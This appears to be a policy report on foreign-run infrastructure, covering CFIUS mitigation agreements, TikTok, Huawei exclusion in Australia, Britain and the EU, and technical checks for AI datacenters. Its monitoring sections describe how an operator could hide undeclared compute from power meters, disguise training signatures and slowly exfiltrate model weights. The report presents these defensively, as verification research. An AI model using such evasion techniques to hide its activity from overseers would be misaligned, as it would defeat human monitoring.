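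The China Telecom case is limited evidence for mitigation agreements, because the company would probably have lost its international permission even if it had kept all its promises. The FCC treated the broken promises as a separate reason for ending the permission, but it also relied on Chinese government control and a changed view of the threat from China. Shortly before the decision, the company offered to consider conditions that would give officials more insight into its operations. The FCC judged that officials could not trust it to keep a stricter agreement, and that no conditions would resolve their concern about its ownership.

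Revocation also did not stop China Telecom Americas from routing internet traffic, because that service did not need the FCC's permission. A host would have the same problem if its datacenter permit covered only the building or selling cloud services to the public, since the operator could keep using the machines for its own work.

### The T-Mobile penalty and other CFIUS fines

CFIUS has imposed most of its fines since 2023. It lists nine penalties from 2018 to 2024, totalling about $91 million. Two-thirds of that came from T-Mobile, whose majority owner is the German company Deutsche Telekom. T-Mobile had signed an agreement in 2018 to win approval for its purchase of Sprint. CFIUS found that between August 2020 and June 2021 the company failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and did not report some incidents promptly, which delayed the government's investigation.

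Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the $60 million penalty was the committee's largest. T-Mobile blamed technical problems that arose while it was combining its systems with Sprint's, and said they affected data from a small number of law enforcement requests. It also said it had reported them in good time. The dispute over timing shows how much the government relied on the company to report what had happened inside the network.

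The penalty came more than three years after the last violation. It was about 0.26% of the $23 billion purchase price, so the money alone was probably a weak deterrent. The publicity may have mattered more, since CFIUS usually doesn't publicly name the companies it penalises.

Some of the smaller cases involved breaches that were visible from outside, but the government still needed someone to keep checking for them. One company paid $990,000 because it twice failed to keep a statement about its foreign ownership on its website. CFIUS listed the length of the violations and the company's failure to report them among the aggravating factors. Another company paid $8.5 million after its majority shareholders arranged the removal of all the independent directors, which left it with no security director and no working security committee.

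CFIUS sometimes issues only a formal letter for a first, limited and accidental breach. It sent one to a company that had failed to keep protected information on a separate network. This leniency encourages companies to admit mistakes. A host that depends on an operator's own reports may want to be similarly lenient, but impose much larger penalties for breaches the operator conceals.

### TikTok's proposed American arrangement

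The most ambitious design came from TikTok, the video app that belonged to the Chinese company ByteDance. CFIUS began investigating TikTok in 2019, and in August 2022 TikTok submitted a draft agreement with far more detailed controls than China Telecom's three-page letter. TikTok said it had spent more than $2 billion on the effort, which it called Project Texas.

Under the draft, a separate company called TikTok U.S. Data Security would control American users' protected data and the systems that handled it. The government would approve its directors. The American company Oracle would store the data and run the app on its cloud service. Oracle would also inspect the source code, build the app from it and send the finished version to the app stores. Outside auditors and a monitor would report on compliance. In some circumstances the government could order TikTok to suspend the service in the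 United States.

This would have solved several problems that made earlier agreements fail. An American company would hold the data and see the traffic, so the government would not have to ask ByteDance for logs. The app would be built from inspected code, which HCSEC spent years trying to achieve with Huawei's products. But Oracle was not a fully independent inspector, because TikTok was also an important customer.

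The US government still judged the plan insufficient, and explained why in court in 2024. Under the plan, some data about Americans would still flow to ByteDance, and engineers in China would still work on the software that chooses which videos people see. The source code had about two billion lines, which Oracle estimated would take three years to review, and it changed constantly. Officials believed that neither they nor Oracle could reliably detect a breach, and they did not trust ByteDance to comply unless it risked being caught.

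TikTok replied that it had already put much of the plan into effect, and that officials had stopped negotiating seriously after August 2022. The courts did not have to decide whether the plan would have worked, because they deferred to the government's judgment about the risk. The evidence therefore shows only that a government with unusually large resources did not think it could supervise the plan, not that the plan would have failed.

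In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business or lose access to US app stores and hosting companies. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcement while the parties negotiated a sale. In January 2026 a joint venture took over the business. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX each own 15% of the joint venture, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%. The joint venture stores American users' data with Oracle and retrains the recommendation software on that data.

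Much of the technical design therefore remained in place under different owners. ByteDance still licenses the recommendation software to the joint venture and runs some commercial activities such as advertising, so the separation is incomplete. A middle power could similarly ask a foreign AI company to let a local firm own and run its datacenter. The local firm would then control the administrator accounts, but it would probably still need foreign chips, updates and model weights.

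### What outsiders could check

In the American agreements, outsiders could most easily check clauses about visible things, such as where a control room was, or whether a supplier's equipment was in use, a post was filled or a public notice had been published. The clauses that mattered most for preventing spying covered who had read data, how well the company protected it and whether a foreign government had asked for it. To check these, the government relied far more on the company.

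Careful wording can make such clauses easier to check, for example by banning working accounts abroad instead of the misuse of records. Officials can also test whether the logs are complete by opening a harmless file at a time the company doesn't know about and checking whether this appears in the log.

### Clauses for an AI datacenter agreement

An agreement for an AI datacenter could combine the more successful American clauses with the claims a host most needs to verify. The numbers below are starting points for negotiation.

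| Subject | Possible clause | How the host could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | No employee of the operator can read the listed data without a key that the host holds | Testers try to open the files with the operator's accounts |
| Local control | Staff in the host country can run the site for 30 days without any system abroad | A yearly drill |
| Use of the machines | The operator supplies a weekly list of customers and jobs, with the chip-hours for each | Comparison with power use; the purpose of a job still rests on the operator's word |
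| Logs | The operator sends a live copy of administrators' session records to a system that the host controls | Test logins that should appear in the copy |
| Equipment and software | The operator gets approval before using a new supplier and removes banned items by a set date | Inventory, random inspections and code review |
| Security officer | The host approves the officer's appointment and dismissal, and the operator fills a vacancy within 30 days | Private meetings with the officer every three months |
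| Inspection | Inspectors can enter the control room at 30 minutes' notice and the machine halls within a day | At least four unannounced visits a year |
| Audit | The host chooses the auditor, and the operator pays through a government fund | The host's own tests of part of the auditor's work |
| Notice | The operator reports security incidents, changes of ownership and foreign demands for data, unless the law forbids it | Company registers for ownership; very little for secret demands |
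| Penalties | The operator deposits money in advance and loses a fixed amount for each day of delay | The dates of requests and replies |
| Review | The host can reopen the agreement every three years and whenever the operator replaces its chips | The dates in the agreement |

The parent company should sign the agreement along with its local subsidiary, as Singapore Technologies Telemedia did for Global Crossing. The subsidiary may have no power to change software or restrict accounts that the parent controls. The agreement should also require the operator to obtain whatever the host needs from the chipmaker, which will not usually be a party.

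A contract with the host cannot cancel the operator's duties under its home country's law. If an American court orders a company to produce data and the agreement forbids it, the company will have to violate either the order or the agreement. Clauses that make disclosure technically impossible, such as the one on keys, therefore protect the host better than clauses that forbid it.

Daily penalties would work well against delay, the most common form of resistance. At $100,000 a day, China Telecom Americas would have lost $17.6 million while officials waited for its cybersecurity policies. A deposit makes the penalties easier to enforce because the host does not have to pursue a foreign company for the money. For serious breaches, the host could also refuse permission for new buildings or more electricity, which would hurt an operator that plans to expand but would not cut off existing users.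 Firms in the host country may have to give assurances to Washington in return for American chips, so the host should make sure that the mitigation agreement is compatible with those assurances.

The host should also limit the agreement to what its staff can enforce. Four unannounced visits a year, a drill, regular log tests and quarterly meetings would probably keep a small team busy at a single site. A country with two inspectors would do better to sign five precise clauses and test each one every few months than to sign all eleven and wait for the operator's annual report.

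## Restricting or removing a supplier

A host can restrict a supplier when inspection and binding agreements no longer give it enough confidence in that supplier. It can keep the supplier out of the most sensitive parts of a network, cap its share of the rest, ban new purchases, or order companies to remove equipment they have installed. A purchase ban affects only a phone company's future purchases, but a removal order makes the company replace working equipment while customers are using the network. Australia and Britain both considered these measures for Huawei's 5G equipment and at first reached different conclusions.

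### Australia's case for exclusion

In August 2018 the Australian government barred Huawei and ZTE from supplying 5G equipment. Marise Payne, the foreign minister, said the policy applied to any company with conflicting obligations, according to Synergia Foundation's *Huawei*. Ministers expected 5G to connect water and electricity systems, remote surgery and driverless vehicles, according to their statement in King & Wood Mallesons' *5G snapshot series*. Losing a 5G network could therefore do far more harm than losing a phone service.

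Simeon Gilding's team at the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency, tried to design controls that would stop a hostile intelligence service from using its own country's suppliers to get into Australian networks. They wrote pages of measures and concluded that these would not work. Gilding described the work in a January 2020 article, republished in ASPI Strategist's *Editors’ picks for 2020* (2020).

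The team then asked what their own agency could do as an attacker if it had the powers in China's National Intelligence Law and could give orders to a 5G supplier. Gilding answered that "we could be awesome, no one would know", and that the agency could plausibly deny everything if someone did find out. By then the target country would have spent billions on the equipment the agency was using to spy on it, and could not easily reverse course.

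Gilding reasoned that hacking is difficult because an outsider has to find a flaw in a particular piece of equipment, and often has to combine several to get in. A supplier already has access because it maintains the equipment. Code review does not solve this, since the next update can replace the code that the examiners approved. He imagined the update arriving while the network was down and customers were furious, when nobody would want to delay a repair to study it.

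Gilding also doubted that a phone company could confine the danger to the masts, because a mature 5G network can run its core functions wherever they work best, including at sites near the customer. Encryption would still protect much of the data from being read or altered, but whoever controlled the masts could cut the service. He acknowledged that 4G networks already had this weakness.

The argument does not depend on Huawei having done anything wrong or on its products being badly made. But it is an intelligence agency's judgment of its own abilities, which outsiders can't check. It is also little help in judging how likely China would be to risk getting caught, which could ruin one of its most successful exporters. Gilding relied on China's record of hacking foreign networks as evidence of intent.

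The technical part of the argument applies to any supplier whose government can give it secret orders, so that government's intent matters a great deal. Gilding avoided ruling out every foreign supplier by limiting his warning to states that do not share the host's interests. A host considering an American-run AI datacenter can accept everything he says about access and still reasonably decide to trust the United States. That would be a political judgment, which no site inspection could confirm.

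### Britain's case for managing the risk

Gilding was criticising a British policy, published on 28 January 2020, that let Huawei supply part of the country's 5G networks. The technical case for the policy is in NCSC (2020), which advises phone companies on high-risk vendors. The NCSC assumed that attacks on British networks were certain and that some would succeed, whoever made the equipment. It wanted companies to design networks that could contain an intrusion, and to limit how much any high-risk vendor could increase the risk.

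| Part of the network | Limit on a high-risk supplier |
|---|---|
| Core, management and security functions | None of its equipment |
| 5G masts | At most 35% of sites and 35% of expected traffic |
| Full-fibre broadband | At most 35% of the premises a network serves |
| 4G masts | Two suppliers, with roughly half each |
| Government and safety-related networks, and masts near certain security sites | None of its equipment |

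A phone company could use only one high-risk supplier, and only under a mitigation plan that the NCSC had designed.

The cap on 5G masts limited both the number of Huawei masts and the share of traffic they carried, because some masts are busier than others. A company with 20,000 masts could have used Huawei for 7,000 of them (35%), but not for the 7,000 busiest, because those would carry more than 35% of the traffic. If Huawei's masts all failed, the other 13,000 would keep working, though some places would lose coverage. The NCSC also wanted to avoid leaving British companies with too few suppliers, since a fault in one supplier's products would then affect more of the country.

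*The UK's New Way on Huawei*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, supports this approach. It notes that the Banbury evaluation centre may have given Britain a closer look at Huawei's technology than at any other supplier's, and argues that a country with little technology of its own has no choice but to manage the risk. Gilding, by contrast, saw the Oversight Board's "limited assurance" as evidence that inspection at the centre was not working, and the 35% cap as an admission that Britain could not fully control the danger.

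The NCSC agreed that no controls could make Huawei safe in the core. The two countries disagreed about whether the masts could be kept separate from it. Britain had the better case for the networks of 2020, when companies were mostly adding 5G radios to existing systems. Gilding's objection becomes stronger as sensitive functions spread through the network.

They also disagreed about how much an attacker would gain from a supplier's help. The NCSC thought a hostile state had easier ways in than a backdoor, whereas Gilding thought good defences had made those other ways much harder. Later events give some support to the British view. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into several large American phone companies, including AT&T and Verizon, which did not rely on Huawei equipment. Excluding Huawei may still have been useful, though, because attacking through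 a supplier could take less effort and be harder to detect.

Australia and Britain also started from different positions. Australia acted before its phone companies had built most of their 5G networks, while Britain had been managing Huawei's presence in its fixed networks since 2005. Excluding Huawei would have cost Britain more, so the two governments could have chosen differently even if they agreed about the danger.

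### How American sanctions ended the British arrangement

Britain's January 2020 policy lasted less than six months. American sanctions had not seriously threatened it at first. The May 2019 restrictions generally covered products only if more than 25% of their content was American, and Huawei had stockpiled parts and begun replacing American chips with its own designs. In December 2019, the NCSC's early view was that it could oversee the redesigned products.

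On 15 May 2020 the US government closed this route. Under the new rule, a chipmaker anywhere in the world needed an American licence to make chips that Huawei had designed, if it used controlled American tools or software. The NCSC believed this covered nearly every advanced chip that Huawei designed. It saw three ways for Huawei to keep supplying Britain without breaking American law:

- Huawei could rebuild its products around other companies' chips. The NCSC expected this to introduce new faults, and the US could easily tighten the rule again.
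- It could develop its own chipmaking tools and factories. The NCSC thought such work would normally take decades.
- The US could lift or relax the sanctions, which the NCSC considered unlikely.

Either kind of new product would have been much harder to examine. The centre in Banbury would have had to study unfamiliar design tools as well as the equipment, with staff it already struggled to recruit. The NCSC concluded that gaining confidence in this equipment might be impossible.

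On 14 July, ministers announced that phone companies could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December 2020 and had to remove all of it from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020) gives the sanctions as the reason. The NCSC's revised advice supports this explanation, because it still covered Huawei equipment made before the sanctions, including 5G equipment. The NCSC would probably not have let companies keep using that equipment if examiners had found a backdoor.

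Ministers still went further than the NCSC, which had advised against buying the affected 5G equipment but had not called for removing everything already installed. Removal made practical sense, since old equipment eventually needs spare parts and upgrades. Politics probably mattered too. The US government and a group of the prime minister's own MPs had been pressing him to exclude Huawei since January.

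The UK government expected its ban on Huawei 5G equipment to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by up to three years, according to *UK 5G network faces three-year delay and £2bn extra cost* (Johnston, 2020). BT and Vodafone had warned that removing the equipment would take at least five years (ITPro, *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn*), and ministers gave the industry almost seven and a half years. The order had no legal force until October 2022, when ministers served formal notices on 35 companies (UK government, *Huawei legal notices issued*, 2022).

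### Removal in the United States and Germany

The American removal programme ran short of money. In 2020 Congress told the FCC to reimburse smaller phone companies, many of them rural, for replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment, and provided $1.9 billion. The FCC then approved about $4.98 billion in costs, so it could initially pay each company only about 40 cents per dollar of approved costs. Many companies asked for more time. Congress did not let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion until December 2024.

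Germany negotiated a slower and narrower withdrawal. In July 2024 the government agreed with Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica that the operators would remove Huawei and ZTE components from the 5G core by the end of 2026. They have until the end of 2029 to replace the two suppliers' software for managing the masts and transport network, and they can keep the equipment on the masts. This arrangement saves a lot of money and addresses the most powerful form of access, but Germany will still need Huawei for parts and repairs.

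### What removal would cost Europe

The most widely quoted estimate for the European Union is €30 billion to €40 billion, from *The cost of removing designated third-country vendors from EU telecoms networks* (2026) by GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' trade association. Seven phone companies paid for the study and supplied the cost figures: Deutsche Telekom, Fastweb, MEO, Orange, Telefónica, United Group and Vodafone. Several of them would have to replace a lot of equipment, so they had an interest in a high estimate.

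Strand Consult's *Fact-Check* disputes the result, but the consultancy is not neutral either, because it has argued for years against using Chinese suppliers. The accounting firm KPMG and the China Chamber of Commerce to the EU give a still higher figure.

| Source of estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | EU mobile networks, over three years | €9–12 billion |
| GSMA Intelligence | EU mobile, fixed and transport networks | €30–40 billion |
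| KPMG and the China Chamber of Commerce to the EU | Losses to EU telecom companies and related businesses, 2026–2030 | About €57 billion |
| Strand Consult | Huawei 5G radio equipment in Germany | €2.5 billion |

These estimates differ in scope. Udinmwen (2026), in *Europe's telecom operators warn Huawei ban could cost tens of billions more*, described €40 billion as four times the Commission's figure, but the Commission counted only mobile networks. For those networks, GSMA Intelligence estimated €16 billion to €22 billion, a little under twice the Commission's figure.

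GSMA Intelligence had data from companies with nearly half of the EU's mobile connections, and reached its upper figure by assuming that all the others would face the same average cost per connection. That average is probably too high for the others. In GSMA Intelligence's own database, 71% of the companies it surveyed had launched a network with a high-risk supplier in the previous ten years, against 51% of the rest. Strand Consult estimates that only about 30 of the EU's 100 or so 5G networks still rely heavily on such suppliers for their masts. But the GSMA Intelligence figure leaves out the value of discarded equipment and any disruption to service. It also excludes higher prices from the remaining suppliers, which GSMA Intelligence expects to add about €8.5 billion to investment costs between 2027 and 2030.

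Strand Consult based its German figure on 46,000 sites at about €50,000 each, which multiplies out to €2.3 billion. The same price per site seems plausible for Austria, where the phone company Drei expects to pay several hundred million euros to replace equipment at several thousand sites, according to Xinhua's *Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines* (2026).

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what would have happened without a ban. Suppose a mast's equipment costs €50,000 and lasts ten years. A company that has to replace it after seven years loses only the last three years of use, worth about €15,000, because it would have had to buy a replacement anyway. After ten years it would lose almost nothing. A long deadline can therefore make removal much cheaper, but the supplier keeps its access in the meantime. Strand Consult points to Denmark, where two of the three mobile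 networks once relied on high-risk suppliers and independent tests now rank the country's 5G among Europe's best.

### The EU Cybersecurity Act revision

The EU has been debating a common deadline since 20 January 2026, when the European Commission proposed a revision of its Cybersecurity Act. The revision would let the Commission designate whole countries as cybersecurity concerns and exclude suppliers tied to them from important systems in 18 sectors. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) reports that once the EU listed a supplier as high-risk, mobile companies would have at most 36 months to remove its components from key parts of their networks. Strand Consult expects the law to take effect in 2028, which would put the deadline in about 2031.

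The proposal would cover more than telecom equipment. *EU Cybersecurity Act 2.0 proposal*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists limits on outsourcing, data transfers and remote data processing among the possible measures. Such limits could affect a foreign-run datacenter even if all its hardware stayed in place.

In a letter to parliament on 19 June, the Dutch justice minister said that designating entire countries could have far-reaching economic and geopolitical consequences, and that the criteria were unclear. Xinhua's *EU cybersecurity revision could cost the Netherlands up to 2.2 bln euros* (2026) reports the letter alongside a study, commissioned by a Netherlands–China business council, that estimates first-year losses for Dutch businesses at €290 million to €2.2 billion. According to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*, EU governments also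 proposed making the 36-month deadline more flexible, depending on the level of risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives.

On 15 September the chief executives of 17 European telecom companies warned in a letter that the rules could cost the industry up to €40 billion, as Euronews' *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown* (2026) reports. Orange, Deutsche Telekom and Telefónica, whose chief executives signed the letter, had helped pay for the GSMA Intelligence study, so the letter is not independent support for the study's figure. In the same letter, Connect Europe's *Correcting the course to support European Tech Leadership*, the executives ask for policies that help European companies build their own AI and cloud services. They therefore wanted Europe to depend less on foreign technology in a market they hoped to enter, but objected to the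 cost of replacing it in their own networks.

China opposed the law throughout. In April its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the EU discriminated against Chinese companies, according to MLex's *China warns EU of countermeasures over planned Cybersecurity Act revisions* (2026). In June China told a World Trade Organization meeting that the proposal broke trade rules, and asked the EU to delete or substantially change the parts on countries and high-risk suppliers (Global Times, *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting*, 2026). Xinhua's *China voices serious concern over certain EU countries' ban on Chinese equipment* (2026) reports that on 12 November the commerce ministry also objected to bans by individual EU countries.

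In late November Politico reported that EU governments had dropped the plan to designate countries because they feared Chinese retaliation. Kitson (2026) notes in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* that they kept the power to ban individual companies and order the removal of dangerous equipment. The EU could therefore still exclude Huawei, but it would have to make its case against each supplier separately. The governments still have to agree the final law with the European Parliament, where the Dutch member Bart Groothuis has criticised the decision to drop the plan.

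If 27 governments acting together softened a law because of possible retaliation, a single middle power should expect at least as much pressure when it tries to remove a foreign AI company.

### Exit terms for an AI datacenter

Phone companies can replace masts a few at a time and buy new ones from Ericsson or Nokia. If the operator of an AI datacenter leaves with its machines, the host may keep only a building and a grid connection. Even if the chips stay, a new operator may need an American licence to take them over and will need software updates from the chipmaker.

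Britain's advice on managed services is therefore a closer precedent than its rules for masts. Where phone companies paid Huawei to run parts of their networks, the NCSC told them to have a plan to replace it immediately, and to end the arrangement at once if they couldn't prepare one. An AI host can follow that advice after a site opens only if it has already arranged another operator or planned how to continue essential services without the site.

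The milder restrictions are much easier to apply before anyone depends on the site. A host could keep defence and emergency services off it from the first day. It could also cap the share of government AI work, measured in chip-hours, that runs on any one operator's machines. A cap should also apply to the combined share of all operators under the same home government. Using two American operators would protect the host if one company failed, but a single US government order could stop both.

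Chip replacement gives the host a natural time to withdraw. AI chips last three to six years, so a permit could require new approval for each generation. If the host refused approval, the site would run down as its existing chips aged, and little working equipment would go to waste. Immediate removal would be far more expensive. If a site has $3 billion of chips with a useful life of five years, closing it after one year would waste about $2.4 billion, while closing it after four would waste $600 million.

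The permit should specify who pays this cost. The host might compensate the operator for the remaining value if the host ends the arrangement for political reasons, but pay nothing if the operator has broken its agreement. Without such terms, the host risks a long legal dispute. Huawei brought an international arbitration claim against Sweden after Sweden excluded it from 5G.

The host should also be able to end the arrangement without proving that the operator did anything wrong. Britain never proved that Huawei had planted a backdoor. It changed its policy because US sanctions made Huawei's future equipment too hard to examine. A permit could let the host stop expansion, and later end the operator's role, if the operator or chipmaker comes under sanctions, the operator's ownership changes, or inspectors can no longer check new equipment.

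After the host gives an operator notice to leave, the operator may still run the site for years, with less reason to cooperate because it has no future there. The host should therefore hold the operator's deposit and keep its own right to inspect the site until the operator has returned the host's data, deleted its copies and closed all its remote-access accounts.

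## Technical checks inside an AI datacenter

The checks inspectors can make on an AI datacenter range from reading an electricity meter to repeating the operator's work on other chips. A host will probably find it easiest to start with the checks that need the least access, because an operator has less to fear from a meter on a cable than from an inspector who can see its code. The table lists the checks roughly from least access to most.

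| Check | Access the host needs | Claim it helps to test | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling records | Meters on the supply and on rows of machines | The machines run only declared work | Meters work today; ways of interpreting them need development |
| Chip inventory and seals | Entry to the machine halls | The hardware is what the operator says it is | Works today |
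| Cameras | Permanent equipment at doors and in the halls | Outsiders cannot steal or sabotage equipment | Works today |
| Network traffic volumes | Counters on the cables that leave the site | Outsiders cannot steal model weights | Counting works today; devices for checking contents later are only designs |
| Attestation | Signed reports from the chips | The hardware and software are what the operator says they are | Works for single machines; whole sites need development |
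| Confidential computing | The operator's agreement to use it, and attestation reports | The operator cannot read the host's data | On sale today, with limits |
| Re-running samples of work | The operator's code, data and weights, in a secure facility | Declared jobs are what the operator says they are | Needs development |

### Power and cooling

The host installs its own meter on the site's supply cable, so the readings do not pass through equipment the operator controls. It compares the energy used with the energy the declared jobs should have needed. Cooling records provide a cross-check, because nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. Cooling water that flows at 1,000 litres a second and comes out 10°C warmer than it went in carries away about 42 megawatts of heat. If the electricity meter shows only 30 megawatts, either an instrument is wrong or the site has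 another source of power.

Power meters inside the site can narrow the search. The reading at the gate should equal the sum of the readings from the machines and the cooling equipment, apart from small losses. A larger gap suggests an undeclared use of power. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) reports that the Canadian electricity company BC Hydro compared meters in this way to find cannabis growers who were stealing power, and cut the theft by more than 80%. The paper is about finding secret datacenters on a national grid, but the same comparison could expose hidden machines at a declared site. Parshall estimates that 16 Nvidia H100 chips and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts. In meter records from the Caltech campus, a jump of that size would stand out even during the day. Power use in a large AI datacenter probably varies much more, so the host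 would need meters on small groups of machines.

The host cannot work out how much computing was done just from knowing where the power went. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule per arithmetic operation on an Nvidia A100 chip, depending mostly on how precisely the chip stored the numbers.

In their worst case, the host knows the number format of the declared work, which takes up 42% of a chip's capacity. The operator could spend the other 58% of the time on hidden work in a less precise format, which this chip handles twice as fast, so the hidden work could equal 116% of what the chip can do in the declared format. The host could not detect this with the meter, because the declared work might have used only half the energy that the host has to allow for it. The 116% is an upper limit, but a work schedule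 that Kimpson and colleagues designed could still hide at least 41%.

The limit falls to 5.9% if the host can also re-run the declared work under matching conditions and the operator accepts other restrictions. At a site with 100,000 chips, that is still the output of 5,900 chips. A margin of 1% would therefore be very hard to reach from power readings.

The pattern of power use over time is better evidence of what kind of work the chips are doing. When thousands of chips train a model together, they all calculate and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Answering users' requests usually produces a much less regular pattern. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter that took at least two readings a second. From five minutes of data, it detected at least 96% of training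 runs that the operator made no effort to hide, and it raised a false alarm in 1% of the five-minute periods when the site was serving users. That would be about three false alarms a day, so the host would want to combine results from many periods before sending inspectors.

An operator can disguise the rhythm that training creates in a site's power draw. The most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tried went undetected through a full day of monitoring in 13% of simulated runs. In a small real experiment, using it required 93% more computing to train an equally good model. Equipment that smooths the power draw to protect the grid could also hide the rhythm, so the host should put a meter between that equipment and the chips. Other repetitive work can look like training and cause a false alarm.

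Sensors close to a chip can pick up more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a current sensor on one Nvidia H200 to distinguish training from other work with 97% accuracy, on models that were new to the detector. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that suits a host better because it looks for any undeclared work, not just training. The monitor records the chip's current during permitted work and then checks for departures from those recordings. In the test, it detected all 188 periods of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

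The monitor's weak point is its recording of permitted work. If undeclared work gets into the recording, the monitor can miss similar work later without any sign of a problem. Leaving out declared work is easier to notice because it usually causes constant false alarms. The host therefore has to witness the recording, repeat it on several days, and sometimes have someone run known undeclared work to see whether the monitor raises an alarm.

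Kimpson used one chip and one small model. A commercial site may run many models for many customers, and the recordings would have to cover all of them.

### Chip inventories, seals and cameras

To count chips, inspectors need to enter the machine halls but don't need access to software. The operator gives them a list of serial numbers and positions, which they check against delivery records and the racks. They then open a random sample of servers and compare the circuit boards with a reference unit that the host has already examined. Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately.

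Seals reduce the need to repeat the count. A seal is a numbered tag or loop that breaks or visibly changes if someone opens the rack, and nuclear inspectors have used them for decades. They are less practical for busy AI servers, because technicians have to open the racks to replace failed parts. If 5% of a site's 100,000 chips failed each year, staff would open racks about 14 times a day. The host could reserve seals for equipment that rarely changes, such as its own meters and any racks the operator has declared switched off.

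Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, recommend powering off hardware whose use inspectors cannot verify, and checking continuously that it stays off. A sealed rack with no power can't run undeclared work, so switching off spare machines leaves the host with fewer chips whose use is uncertain.

An inventory could miss machines in a room that the inspectors don't know about. The host has an advantage here because it approves the building. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) describes inspections during construction that check for hidden rooms, and notes that this is hard to do at an existing site. Even an accurate inventory can mislead, because a chip that looks genuine and has the right serial number may contain an altered circuit.

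Cameras at doors, loading bays and the ends of rows record who comes in and whether equipment goes out between inspectors' visits. Inspectors can compare the footage with the entry log and the list of repairs. This helps against theft and sabotage on site, but cameras don't record what an administrator does after logging in from abroad. Someone could also block the view or replace the footage, so the host needs tamper-evident cameras, its own copy of the recordings, and occasional visits to check the cameras. The operator will probably want the cameras pointed away from screens.

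### Network traffic

A counter on the cables that leave the site can record how much data passes, when, and to which addresses, without reading the contents. Text takes up very little space, even though a chatbot service adds about 200 bytes of packaging to each token, or piece of a word, that it sends (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*). At that rate, a site that produces a million tokens a second would send out roughly 200 megabytes a second.

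A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a million megabytes. Copying it out in ten minutes would raise outgoing traffic by about 1,700 megabytes a second, which would be obvious. The same copy spread over four weeks would add only about 0.2% to normal traffic, and a traffic counter would probably not detect it. Counting traffic is even less useful for protecting the host's documents, because a confidential file may be no larger than an ordinary reply. Traffic counts can still reveal unexpected connections to a foreign control plane.

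A host that wants a site only to serve models could limit the traffic between chips as well as count it, since chips that train together exchange far more data than chips that answer questions. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry text but not the updates needed for training across several groups. They thought this would need only minor changes to existing technology. However, the limit would hamper an operator that later wanted to serve a model too large for one group.

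Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would let a host check the contents of traffic later. It would hash the data entering and leaving the site and send only the hashes to the host, while the operator kept the data. If the host asked about a particular message, the operator would have to produce data that matched the hash, so it could not invent an innocent version. The data would then be examined in a secure facility, so the host's inspectors would not have to read customers' messages.

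The design works only if inspectors can make sure that no other cable or radio link leaves the site. It would make the results of undeclared work harder to send out, but would not directly detect the work. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

### Attestation

Attestation lets a host check what a chip is and what software it has loaded. The chip signs a report with a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. Because attestation relies on these digital signatures, the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 matter here, although the companies have not said which algorithms are affected.

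Nvidia burns a unique private key into each chip during manufacture, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. Only a security processor inside the chip can use the key. Nvidia also issues certificates, which are signed statements linking the chip's public key to Nvidia's own.

When the machine starts, a small piece of trusted code measures the next piece of software by calculating its hash, then hands over control to it. Each piece does the same for the next. Attestation uses these hashes to give an outsider evidence of what was loaded. Many machines also use secure boot, which refuses to load software without the manufacturer's signature.

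In the toy example of matching code to binaries, the approved program had a hash of 384 and the altered one had a hash of 388. An attestation check of a machine that should be running the approved program might go like this:

1. The host's computer, called the verifier, sends the chip a random number, such as 7,291.
2. The chip returns a signed report containing its identity, the hash of its software and the number 7,291.
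3. The verifier checks the signature, and follows the certificates from the chip's key up to Nvidia's.
4. It checks that the report contains 7,291. An old report would contain a different number, so the operator can't reuse one from before a software change.
5. It compares the hash with its list of approved software. It accepts 384 and rejects 388.

According to *EnclaveX* (2026), Nvidia's Hopper chips sign the report with a separate key, which they create at startup and certify with their factory key. *C8s* (2026) explains that other software on the machine cannot forge the report because the signing keys trace back to the manufacturer. But anyone who extracted the private key could produce false reports that passed every step.

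Unlike binary equivalence, attestation provides evidence of what a machine has loaded, but it does not show that the software is safe. A signed report containing a hash is useful only if examiners have reviewed the source code, built the program themselves and obtained the same hash. Otherwise, the host knows only that the machine is running the version the operator named.

A report about start-up may also miss later changes, such as an approved program loading a new model or new settings without changing its own hash. The host should therefore require the program to record what it loads. The report also does not show where the chip is, but Scher and Thiergart discuss estimating this from how long the chip takes to answer. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond can be at most about 100 kilometres away.

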